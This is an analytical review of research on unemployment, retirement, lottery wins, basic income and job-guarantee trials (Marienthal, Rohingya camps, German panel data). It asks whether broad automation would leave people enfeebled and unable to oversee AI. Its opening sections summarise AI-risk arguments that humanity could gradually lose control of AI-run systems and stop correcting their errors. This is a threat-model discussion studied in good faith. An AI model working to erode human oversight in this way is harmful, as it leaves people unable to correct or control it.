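# What evidence on life without work says about human enfeeblement under broad automation

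## The fear of enfeeblement and the evidence that can test it

Human enfeeblement is a lasting decline in people's mental, practical or civic abilities, caused by relying on machines or having no need to use those abilities. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the term when discussing broad automation, a possible future in which machines do most paid work and the economy does not need most adults as workers. They fear that people would gradually lose the knowledge and habits they need to run their own society, and with them the ability to oversee the AI systems running it in their place.

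No society has lived through broad automation, but a large body of research covers people who stopped working, received money without working for it, or handed part of their job to a machine. Most of it had other purposes, such as setting pension ages or judging welfare policy. How relevant it is to enfeeblement depends on exactly what people fear will happen.

### Where the idea comes from

The fear of enfeeblement is older than the computer. E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" describes a civilisation wholly dependent on its machines, and writers on AI still refer to it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, developed the idea into an argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that every generation so far has had to relearn what the previous one knew, because otherwise things would have fallen apart. In an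 interview about the book on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell estimated the total effort at a trillion person-years, based on about a hundred billion people each spending some ten years learning. Once machines can hold the knowledge and look after the civilisation, people no longer have that reason to learn. Russell gives the example of doctors, who go through school, college, medical school and residency for money, for prestige and out of a wish to help. He expects the incentive to disappear at some point. He thinks the process would be almost irreversible, which makes sense because a generation that never learned how things work can't teach the next.

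Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list "human enfeeblement" as a separate type of risk, in which assistance or interference from AI systems makes people physically or mentally weaker. They treat it as an indirect route to extinction, one of the second-tier "hazardous social conditions" that make first-tier disasters more likely. Each first-tier disaster involves an AI system that is at odds with human survival and too powerful for people to stop. Weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable predecessors by failing to coordinate, failing to see how powerful a system is or that its aims are wrong, or releasing it by accident.

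Critch and Krueger distinguish enfeeblement from economic displacement, in which people lose their bargaining power because machines can sustain an economy without them. Displaced people could be as capable as ever and still lack that power. Evidence about skills is therefore relevant to enfeeblement but barely relevant to displacement, although the same automation could cause both.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect people to become gradually dependent on AI even if a generous welfare state provides for the unemployed. People would hand over one function after another for convenience, and as the world grew too complex and fast for them to follow, the only workable answer would be to rely on AI still more. Few would then have a reason to gain knowledge or cultivate skills, and humanity would lose effective control without any machine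 having rebelled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same process as a series of countless small decisions, each sensible for the person who makes it. It adds that someone who leaves financial planning or career choices to AI may also lose the ability to tell when the advice is bad.

Well-behaved AI would not be enough to prevent enfeeblement either. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) assumes AI systems that act in humanity's best interests and still predicts that people would lose skills and autonomy. It compares their position to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. People could insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results, or let the AI decide. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) considers machines that would detect the problem and hold back help so that people had to exert themselves. Russell worries that, because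 exertion is tiring, people would design machines that are a little more helpful than they should be.

These accounts mostly concern knowledge and decision-making. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that they misidentify what is most at risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or outdo people across intellectual tasks generally.) *Human Compatible* warns of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" and recommends a culture of autonomy, agency and ability. For Rousse, the deeper danger is that people stop caring about anything. Care in this sense is a set of skills that need practice. The first is being open to unexpected concerns. The second is putting a vague unease into words that others can use, as the phrase "sexual harassment" did for women who had no name for what they experienced at work.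 The third is committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and the fourth is coordinating with others through requests, promises and the repair of misunderstandings. An AI assistant that schedules, drafts, recommends and smooths things over removes the occasions to practice all four.

The argument is philosophical and offers no data, but it changes what to look for. In Russell's version, the warning sign is a shortage of people who understand power stations or medicine. In Rousse's, enfeeblement would appear earlier and in more ordinary places, such as clubs that can no longer find a treasurer or neighbours who no longer organise anything.

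Enfeeblement has since entered the standard catalogues of AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which Slattery and colleagues compiled from existing frameworks, lists it under "loss of human agency and autonomy". That category also covers people who feel disempowered and people who can no longer shape a fulfilling life, though people could easily feel disempowered without becoming "cognitively enfeebled". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess the repository's 24 risks. Loss of agency was not among the five rated most severe. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical countermeasures, with catastrophe meaning something like a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage to institutions.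 These figures reflect expert belief, and a five-year horizon is better suited to assessing cyberattacks than a decline that might take a generation.

### Five steps from automation to uncorrected errors

The claim is really a chain, and each link can hold or fail separately.

1. Work disappears. Machines take over most paid work and most adults no longer have jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to force this, since firms that keep human staff would lose to firms that do not.
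2. People stop practising or learning. Adults no longer use what they know, and the young no longer acquire it. Researchers can observe the first in anyone who leaves a job. The second is the heart of Russell's argument and much harder to observe.
3. Abilities and civic habits decline, and stay down. A surgeon who is rusty after six months away and back to form within a fortnight is not enfeebled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like chatbots, calls it an open empirical question whether reduced practice leads to durable skill loss, and for which users and tasks.
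4. Fewer people can oversee AI. Human oversight covers monitoring, checking, correcting and stopping AI systems, and deciding how to use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it takes solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails, and that newcomers who lean on AI may never build that knowledge. Still, the average could fall a long way while a small trained corps stayed sharp.
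5. Errors go uncorrected. Weaker overseers miss faults that stronger ones would have caught, and no other safeguard, such as automatic tests or a second AI system, catches them instead.

If each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17 percent. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why solid evidence for a single step does not establish the fear. But people who keep their jobs and leave part of the work to a machine may also lose skill, which researchers call deskilling, and trouble with oversight could then begin long before work disappears.

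Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn the middle of the chain into mathematics. Let H stand for human capability, from 0 to 1, and D for the share of tasks that people delegate to a machine. Capability then changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which happens at rate α, only on the tasks people still do themselves (1 − D), and faster for those who already know something. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation. If people delegate everything, learning stops and capability decays towards zero. A second equation makes delegation rise whenever the machine is more capable than its users, so delegation and loss of skill reinforce each other. As long as the machine stays below the human maximum, the system has two stable end states, one with full capability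 and no delegation, the other with no capability and full delegation.

Park and colleagues' own equation implies that a population in the second state would recover much faster without AI than they conclude. They say it would barely recover, and give a time of 100/α. But with delegation set to zero and ε, the constant that allows for relearning from scratch, at 0.01, capability climbs from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α units of time, some twenty times sooner. People in the model stay trapped because they keep delegating. The calibration is also weak. In each of four fields, Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate to a single observed decline, which leaves no data to test the model, and for airline pilots they treat the share who failed a task as the fraction of skill lost. The model is more useful for showing what believers in the chain assume than as evidence for the chain.

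### The case that people would manage

The economist Betsey Stevenson presents the most developed opposing view in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), which asks whether the income from AI would make people happier and how they would find meaning without jobs. Her answer on income is a qualified yes. Across countries, life satisfaction correlates closely with the logarithm of income per head (about 0.8), so each further dollar adds less satisfaction than the last, and much depends on how widely the gains spread.

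In a Gallup World Poll covering 132 nations, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The gap disappears once researchers take religiosity into account. Boredom, interest and pride in something done yesterday have little to do with national income. In a Japanese government survey that began in 2024, people rate their *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer respondents report somewhat more of it, but volunteering and community life matter much more than income.

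Stevenson's explanation is that people draw meaning from being a parent, spouse, neighbour, adviser or member of a congregation, and that the tight bond between identity and career is recent and typical of educated professionals. For most of history people worked in order to live. Less work need not mean less learning either. When American farms needed fewer hands early in the twentieth century, families sent their children to school in larger numbers than comparable economies did, which is the opposite of what the second step of the chain predicts. (Those children could expect better jobs from their schooling, so the incentive that Russell worries about was still in place.)

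Her main historical case is the home. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food took away much of the skilled labour of housewives. At first, standards of housekeeping rose, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Housewives then faced what Betty Friedan in 1963 called "the problem that has no name", activity without a compelling purpose. They found purpose through education, civic life and, for many, paid employment. Women's participation in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. This is a mixed precedent for broad automation. People did rebuild their lives after machines took over their work, but jobs were one of the main things they rebuilt them around, and broad automation would remove that option.

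The figures on meaning are also limited because they compare richer and poorer countries in which most families live by some kind of work. They are evidence that higher incomes do not bring more meaning, but they offer little evidence on whether meaning survives the end of work. Stevenson cautiously concludes that higher incomes cannot be counted on to protect people from a loss of meaning. She points to men who lost steady jobs and then also withdrew as partners, fathers, neighbours and volunteers. She also notes that British wages barely changed between 1760 and 1840 while output per head grew. Her optimism depends on societies sharing the income and giving real standing to unpaid roles.

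Even complete success on those terms would address only part of the fear, because people can lead full lives without knowing how to check an AI system's work. Stevenson's roles, such as raising children and running a parish, would do much to address Rousse's concern because they give people practice in caring and coordinating. They would do much less to address Russell's, since that practice teaches very little engineering.

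### How researchers measure the effects

Studies of people without work use two measures of well-being that are easy to confuse. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Day-to-day mood is how people feel from moment to moment, which a survey might capture by asking whether they worried or laughed a lot yesterday. The two can differ, as when a nurse on a hard ward rates her life at 8 but spends most afternoons tense. Neither measures ability, which researchers need memory tests, work samples or records of what people do to assess.

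To compare results in different units, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. Suppose life satisfaction in a country has an SD of 2 points and a word-memory test has an SD of 4 words. A drop of 1 point in life satisfaction and a drop of 2 words on the memory test would each be half an SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of half an SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 31st percentile.

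Establishing cause is harder. Ill or unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, so a plain comparison of people with and without work will make joblessness look like the cause of troubles that came before it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. For example, a charity might draw 500 names at random from 1,000 applicants, pay those people a monthly sum, and compare them with the other 500 two years later. In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control determines who is affected. If a government raises the pension age for everyone born after 1 January, people born in that January and the month before differ little except in when they can retire. Trials give clearer evidence of cause but tend to be small and short. Natural experiments can cover whole countries, but they rely on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same dividing line.

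### Five partial cases

Five situations each resemble life under broad automation in some respect. Basic income here means a regular cash payment with no conditions on work or behaviour.

| Case | Does work stop? | Is income kept? | Is it chosen? | Stigma | Everyone at once? | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Yes, usually for a time | No, or only partly through benefits | Mostly not | Often strong | No, though a plant closure can hit a whole town | Working age |
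| Retirement | Yes, usually for good | Largely, through pensions and savings | Often, within pension rules | Little | No, but most of one's age group within some years | Mostly late fifties and over |
| Lottery wins | Seldom completely | Yes, and wealth rises | The win is luck; working less is a choice | Little | No | Adults of all ages |
| Basic income trials | Mostly not | Yes, with the payment on top, for a fixed period | Working less is a choice | Little | Rarely; most trials pay a selected group | Mostly working age |
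| Automation of tasks within a job | No, only some tasks go | Yes | Often the employer's decision | Little | Often across a workplace or occupation | Working age |
| Broad automation, for comparison | Yes, for most adults and perhaps for good | Depends on policy | Mostly not | Unknown | Yes | All, including children |

None of the five matches the last row. Unemployment comes closest in being involuntary, but unemployed people also lose income and standing, so their experience probably makes life without work look worse than it need be. Lottery wins have the opposite fault. They separate money from wages, but most winners keep working, so a finding that winners are doing well is largely about people with jobs and savings. Comparing groups can reduce some of these faults. Retired and unemployed people both lack jobs, so the difference in how they fare, after allowing for age, gives some idea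 of how much harm comes from poverty, shame and lack of choice.

The two causes in the definition of enfeeblement can also occur separately. An unemployed welder has no need to use his skill, but he has no machine at home to weld for him. An airline pilot with an autopilot, or a doctor whose software marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, relies on a machine every day but still has a job, a salary and a licence to keep. Broad automation would combine the two causes, and nobody has studied that combination over a working life.

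Another difficulty is that in every case the rest of society keeps working. Retired people depend on doctors, electricians and officials who still work, and a town full of lottery winners could hire help from the next town. Studies of individuals can detect a loss of skill in people who stop working, but they cannot show what happens when the people around them lose skills too. The effect on well-being could be good or bad. Where nobody has a job, joblessness may carry no shame, and friends would be free at the same hours, but there would also be fewer working colleagues, customers and clubs to draw people out of the house.

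The most serious gap is that none of the five cases includes children who grow up knowing that no employer will ever need what they learn, and Russell's argument depends on those children. Nearly everyone in these studies went to school in a society where people were expected to work, and the older ones had worked for decades before they stopped.

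## Surveys and long-term studies of unemployed people

Nearly every family in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. Two years later only one family in five had a member in regular work. Most unemployed people live among neighbours who still have jobs, so Marienthal is a rare example of a place where almost everybody stopped working at once.

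### Marienthal

*Marienthal*, a book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel first published in German in 1933, describes long unemployment in the village of that name. Marcus, in *Austria*, recounts that Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested studying the village to settle whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. Ten psychologists began work in late 1931. To avoid offending people in distress, each took on a useful task, such as handing out donated clothes or running a sewing class. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, explains that they also checked what people told them. When reports about the children's packed lunches conflicted, they kept their own count and found that parents packed generous lunches just after relief money arrived and had little to give just before the next payment. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), they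 collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 and meal records from about 40 families.

Although the villagers had more free time than ever, they read less and took less part in politics and clubs. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had dropped its borrowing fee and had recently taken over another village's books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 percent despite a special rate for the unemployed, while a lighter, more expensive paper lost only 27 percent. The party lost a third of its members and the nationalist athletic club about half, though both charged unemployed members next to nothing. Turnout at elections stayed above 90 percent, but Austrian law made voting compulsory. Clubs that offered some material benefit did better. The cycling club, which helped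 with insurance, kept its members, and the cremation society grew by 19 percent. The theatre club also became more active, putting on four productions in the panic of 1929 and ten in 1930, though its actors needed more persuading than before.

This looks much like the loss of care and coordination that Rousse fears. When one officer of the local Young Socialists lost his job, he resigned his post and gave up politics. But the figures measure activity and offer little sign that ability declined. Men who could not say how they had spent the morning still kept competent household accounts, and the women could easily account for their money. The Marienthal study is therefore much better evidence that people without work stop using their abilities than that they lose them.

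It was also desperately poor. Household income averaged about a quarter of normal wages. More than two-thirds of the families who kept meal records ate meat at most once a week, and it was usually horse. One father kept his son indoors outside school hours to save what was left of the boy's only shoes. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Unemployment*, describe Austria's unemployment insurance of the time as generous, which is hard to square with any of this. Lazarsfeld's own figures show how much money mattered. He classed 14 percent of the villagers as unbroken, 47 percent as resigned and 39 percent as broken, and their average monthly incomes were 34, 30 and 23 schillings. Nearly all of them lacked work, so work cannot explain much of the difference between them. (Some of it may run the other way, since more resourceful people would have found more odd jobs.)

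### Jahoda's theory of latent functions

Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory. A job's manifest function is to provide an income, and its latent functions are the unintended benefits it provides besides pay. She named five: a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, a share in some collective purpose, status, and regular activity. She thought people need all five to stay mentally well, and that hobbies or volunteering can seldom provide enough of them.

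Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested the theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Employed people reported more of every latent function than unemployed people. Each function also predicted mental health when the researchers held the others constant. Together with income, the five functions accounted for 19 percent of the variation in mental health, which is substantial for this kind of research, but most of the variation has other causes.

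Retired people do not fit the theory well. Paul and colleagues found that they lack the latent functions almost as much as unemployed people do, though they do not lack the income. Yet What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing and employment* (2021) reports that, in British survey data, retired people have higher life satisfaction and lower anxiety than employed people, even after controlling for age and other factors. Perhaps people need less structure and status from outside once they have had a career, or perhaps lacking these things hurts mainly when a person feels that he ought to have a job.

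### How large the loss is and how long it lasts

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) pooled studies published between 1963 and 2004. Unemployed people were 0.54 standard deviations (SD) more distressed than employed people, but in studies that followed people as they became unemployed, distress rose by only 0.19 SD. Some of the larger difference may have existed before people lost their jobs, and some may build up over a long period without work.

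*The Relationship between Unemployment and Wellbeing*, a newer meta-analysis by Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, covers 46 samples from longitudinal studies published between 1990 and 2020. On average, unemployed people scored 0.32 SD lower on well-being, roughly the gap between the 50th and 37th percentiles of the population. For life satisfaction alone, the difference was 0.25 SD, or about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had been out of work for more than a year or two, the difference in overall well-being was 0.76 SD, or 0.53 SD without two less reliable estimates. Unemployment was associated with a larger drop in well-being for men than for women.

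The most informative panel studies use the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has returned to the same people every year since 1984. Layard and De Neve set out the usual method as an equation:

W(i,t) = a₀ + a₁U(i,t) + a₂X(i,t) + f(i) + e(i,t)

W is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. U is 1 if the person is unemployed in that year and 0 otherwise, X stands for things that change, such as income and health, and e is random error. The term f(i) covers everything about the person that stays the same, such as a gloomy temperament, so the equation compares each person's life satisfaction across years. Because X includes income, a₁ measures the loss in life satisfaction that lower income does not explain.

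An early analysis of the German data with this method put the drop at about 1 point out of 10, similar to the effect of being widowed. Layard and De Neve give at least 0.6 points as typical across studies. They also report that the loss unconnected with income is usually about twice the loss that comes from income. If that ratio carried over to broad automation, replacing everyone's wages in full would remove only about a third of the harm. I would be wrong to treat the split as exact, because a year's income is a poor measure of

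 what a household has lost in savings and future earnings. But McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005), in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, who pooled 104 studies, also found no sign that higher unemployment benefits weakened the link between unemployment and poor mental health, though few of the studies allowed that comparison.

People don't seem to adapt to unemployment as they do to many other misfortunes. Germans who stayed unemployed for four years were as dissatisfied at the end as when they lost their jobs. People are also about 0.1 points less satisfied for each year they were out of work in the previous five, even if they now have a job. That effect is much weaker once researchers account for the fear of losing the new job.

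### Retiring from unemployment

If stigma causes much of the harm, unemployed people should feel better once nobody expects them to work, even if nothing else changes. Retirement comes close to that. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used the German panel to follow 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job. The first group's free time stayed the same when they retired, and their household income, adjusted for family size, rose by only 6 percent.

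Unemployed people's average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 in the year they retired and stayed near that level. Among people who retired from jobs, it barely changed, going from 7.17 to 7.16. Hetschko and colleagues explain the difference with the economists Akerlof and Kranton's theory of identity, in which people gain satisfaction from living up to the norms of their social group. A jobless man of 59 breaks his group's norm, but at 61, with a pension, he belongs to a group whose norm he meets, even though he may spend his days the same way.

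The objection that people retire when they expect to enjoy it is weaker here, because German rules obliged many benefit claimants to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. On a poster about the study, Hetschko and colleagues also report a larger gain among people who retired because of outside events. But the change of label from unemployed to retired closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups. The rest, about 0.7 points, reflects the unemployed group's lower incomes, poorer health and less schooling, as well as any lasting harm from unemployment. After adjustment for such differences, men who retired from their first spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from jobs, while the difference among women was only 0.03 points.

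Retirement also ends the search for work. People who had still been looking for a job gained about 0.4 points more when they retired than those who had stopped looking, though that estimate is imprecise. A press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) suggests that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. Whichever explanation is right, many of these people felt better once not working had become permanent and respectable. That is encouraging for broad automation, provided people really are no longer expected to work.

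### Does it help if everyone is unemployed?

Norms about work might weaken by themselves as joblessness spreads. Clark (2001), in *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, looked for evidence of this in seven years of British panel data. Unemployed people had better mental well-being when unemployment was higher in their region, or when their partner or someone else in the household was also out of work. The pattern was much stronger for men.

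Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, found something similar for German men. Across German states, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed men was roughly

gap = 1.92 − 0.03 × unemployment rate in percent

The fitted line puts the gap at about 1.8 points when unemployment is 5 percent and 1.3 points when it is 20 percent. The observed rates ran only from about 4 to 24 percent, and the gap would vanish at 64 percent only if the line continued far beyond that range. The points also scatter widely around the line, and for women the gap grew slightly as unemployment rose.

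The gap between employed and unemployed people can also shrink without unemployed people becoming happier, if employed people become less happy. According to Layard and De Neve's figures for Britain, when 10 people in a community of 100 lose their jobs, those ten lose about 8.5 points of life satisfaction between them, while the 90 who still have jobs lose about 12 between them, presumably because they feel less secure. Under complete automation nobody would have a job left to worry about, but many people could worry about losing theirs in the years leading up to it.

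Later research has further weakened the case that unemployment hurts less where it is more common. Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, analysed about 130,000 people in 137 European regions between 2002 and 2017. Earlier methods could mistake other regional differences that affect how hard unemployment is to bear, such as labour-market policies, for an effect of the unemployment rate. Hajdu and Hajdu therefore let the harm of unemployment vary by region and examined changes in the rate within each one. When unemployment rose, unemployed people fell further behind employed people in life satisfaction. For happiness, the differences were small and statistically insignificant. In Britain, *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* (2020), a study of 15,798 people, found that the benefit of living in a high-unemployment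 area disappeared during the recession.

The likely reason is that high unemployment may make joblessness more normal but also makes jobs harder to find. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010) concluded in *Boon or bane?* that job prospects might matter more than employment status. Among German men, those with good prospects suffered most from high regional unemployment, whether or not they had a job, while those with poor prospects suffered less or even benefited.

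Studies that measure the norm directly give Clark's original idea more support. Hajdu and Hajdu cite work by Stutzer and Lalive, who used Swiss votes on cutting unemployment benefits to gauge the local work ethic and found a smaller well-being gap where that ethic was weaker. *We must challenge the centrality of paid work in our lives* (Sage, 2018) reports from European survey data that unemployed people who care less about the duty to work have higher well-being. Gedikli and colleagues also found the largest well-being losses in countries with the strongest expectation to work, but the relationship was not statistically significant when they measured the norm on a continuous scale.

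So the hopeful inference depends on people no longer expecting one another to work, and mass unemployment does not guarantee that change. In Marienthal, almost everyone was out of work, yet villagers still seemed ashamed of staying in bed late, and women longed to return to the factory. But the village had been idle for only about two years, in a country where most people still worked. Nobody knows whether the norm would have faded after twenty years, or among children who had never seen their parents go to work.

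### Ordinary days and empty hours

Hetschko and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Knabe and colleagues compared how employed and long-term unemployed people felt over the course of a day. The unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives, but their mood during the day was, on average, about the same as that of the employed people.

Unemployed people felt sadder than employed people during similar activities, but they made up for it by spending working hours on leisure, which most people enjoy more than work. For example, an employed woman who rates eight hours of work at 3 and eight hours of free time at 5 has an average of 4. An unemployed woman who rates all sixteen hours at 4 has the same average, although she enjoys her free time less. When asked about her life as a whole, she compares it with the life she thinks she should have, and pleasant free time does little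 to improve that comparison.

According to the Marienthal time sheets, 35 of every hundred men spent the morning idle, 14 spent it at the workmen's club, and 31 did little beyond small errands such as fetching water. Only 12 did substantial work around the house. A 33-year-old man recorded a whole hour for the walk of about 300 yards home from the park, and for the late morning wrote only that midday came around in the meantime. Most men had stopped wearing a watch. They were awake for about 13 hours a day, whereas an employed metalworker in Vienna filled 17 hours with factory work, his children, the newspaper and a party meeting.

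The women's days were full. Three-quarters of them spent the morning on housework, and Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Unpaid duties gave them the structure that the men had lost. But many still wanted the factory back because they missed being around other people, even those who used to do the housework late at night after a shift. This fits Jahoda's idea that work meets several separate needs. The structure the women got from housework also supports Stevenson's hope that unpaid roles could organise people's lives, though machines may take over much of the cooking and mending as well.

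The two studies describe free time very differently. The modern Germans had far more money than the villagers, and probably more to do at home. Neither description establishes whether people keep their abilities, since someone can have a pleasant day without using much of what they know.

### Poor health, lost income and lost work

Gedikli and colleagues found that poor well-being leads to unemployment and that unemployment leads to poor well-being, while Paul and Moser judged the first effect real but weak. Closures of whole firms help separate the two effects, because they take jobs from healthy and unhealthy workers alike. In Germany, people who lost their jobs this way became 0.8 points less satisfied, compared with 0.6 for people who resigned. The American evidence is less consistent. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a systematic review, lists two studies drawn from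 the same national survey. One, of 6,867 older Americans, found no association between job loss from business closures and depressive symptoms. The other found that involuntary job loss was associated with depressive symptoms.

Even a perfect study of closures could not separate the effects of losing wages, daily routine and standing, because workers lose all three at once. Adjusting for income helps account for the lost wages, but not for the fear of becoming poorer still. The evidence from German retirees comes closest to isolating the effect of stigma, but their new pensions also freed them from job applications and from uncertainty about future benefits. Because they were out of work both before and after retiring, their gain does not show how much losing work itself had harmed them.

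## Experiments that gave people work or shortened their hours

Unlike a factory closure, an experiment can separate the effects of work from those of pay. Researchers can give some people without work a job and others the same money without a job, then compare how they fare. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

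### A job or the same money in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar in late 2017 for Bangladesh, which bars them from formal jobs. A trial in the refugee camps there covered 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, in 149 blocks. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month. Researchers randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about 60 US cents) a week each for answering a short survey. People in the cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. People in the work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, also 450 taka a week.

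The job was to walk around the block four times a day and tick off on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. Staff checked the sheets for mistakes and told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the control group, the index rose by 0.21 points in the work group and by 0.06 in the cash group, and the cash effect could not be distinguished from zero. Taken at face value, about 70 percent of the benefit of work came from something other than the money. That is close to the two-thirds that Layard and De Neve's figures imply for unemployment, but the cash estimate is too imprecise for the match to be strong evidence. Depression fell by 0.24 SD in the work group,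 whereas a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15 SD. Unlike the overall index, life satisfaction rose substantially with cash as well as with work.

The workers also did better than the cash group on tests of memory and arithmetic, making this one of the few well-being trials with direct evidence on ability. The job required no reading or mathematics, so Hussam and colleagues suspect that the workers thought more clearly because they were less depressed. The workers may also have tried harder in front of people they saw as their employer. Under either explanation, eight weeks of light work improved people's performance, but this does not show that years without work would reduce their abilities.

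At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, roughly an average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most of them, about 55 percent of all the workers, still preferred the unpaid work. (Hussam and colleagues give the share willing to forgo cash as 66 percent in their published abstract.) Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

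It is less clear why the job helped. Under Jahoda's theory, time structure and social contact would explain the benefit, but workers reported spending their days much as the cash group did, and had only about half a conversation more per day. Giving a random subset of workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. People who had been more idle beforehand gained no more than the rest. The clearest change was in how people ranked their value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Having the title of employee was probably not enough, because well-being fell by about 0.1 SD for each day since a person had last worked.

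Having a job mattered a great deal to men's sense of their worth, even in a camp where almost nobody had one. This is more evidence that mass joblessness doesn't by itself free people from the expectation to work. But these refugees had grown up in a society where men provided for their families, and they had lost their homes and their work only two years earlier. They were also very poor, and 78 percent screened positive for depression at the start. People who were bored but comfortable might respond differently to a part-time clerical job.

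### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian public employment service ran a more ambitious programme in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. It guaranteed a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. The programme then helped them find subsidised work with ordinary employers or hired them in a new social enterprise, for at least the minimum wage for their occupation. They renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly neighbours and refurbished the local museum. Participants proposed some of these projects themselves. They could turn down the job without losing their benefits, but nobody who completed the training refused.

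Kasy and Lehner used three comparisons. For the first, they paired the initial 62 participants by age, sex, education, health and work history, then randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had been able to start work. The second compared Gramatneusiedl with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had closely followed Gramatneusiedl's over the previous decade. The third compared participants with 71 long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, who had no prospect of a guaranteed job.

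In the randomised comparison, average monthly income was 1,280 euros in the early group and 888 in the late group. An index of the benefits of work, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.68 in the early group and 0.57 in the late group. The index has six parts, Jahoda's five latent functions and freedom from financial strain. The financial part improved most and, judging by the separate scores, accounts for nearly a third of the overall rise. Social recognition also improved clearly, from 0.62 to 0.75.

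Evidence for the other benefits is weaker. Time structure rose only from 0.67 to 0.72, a gain that would occur by chance about one time in six if the programme had no effect. Social inclusion rose from 0.52 to 0.76, but people's answers varied so much that this could also be chance. Both tests are one-sided, so they count only chance gains, which makes a positive result easier to reach. Physical health, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Only 43 people answered most of these questions, so the trial could easily have missed moderate effects. The early group had spent only about half their days in a job by then, so the effect of actually working may be roughly double the differences between the groups.

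The gains in income and in the index of benefits lasted a year later, when both groups had been eligible for jobs for at least ten months. That comparison relies on a survey in the other towns, which only about a third of the people approached answered. When people in the late group had only just begun training, they already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in those towns did, 0.61 against 0.50. So some of the gain in social status may have come from the promise of a job, or from being part of a project the town took seriously.

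Kasy and Lehner's study cannot separate the effects of work from those of pay, because the jobs brought both. It shows that a government can create jobs that long-term unemployed people want and benefit from. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the new jobs displaced existing ones. Most of those days were in subsidised jobs, which any job guarantee would have to rely on if employers no longer needed the workers.

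### How many hours are enough

The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same amount from British survey data. They followed 71,113 working-age people for at least two rounds of a national survey between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health in years when they worked different hours. They held household income constant, so extra income should not explain much of the result.

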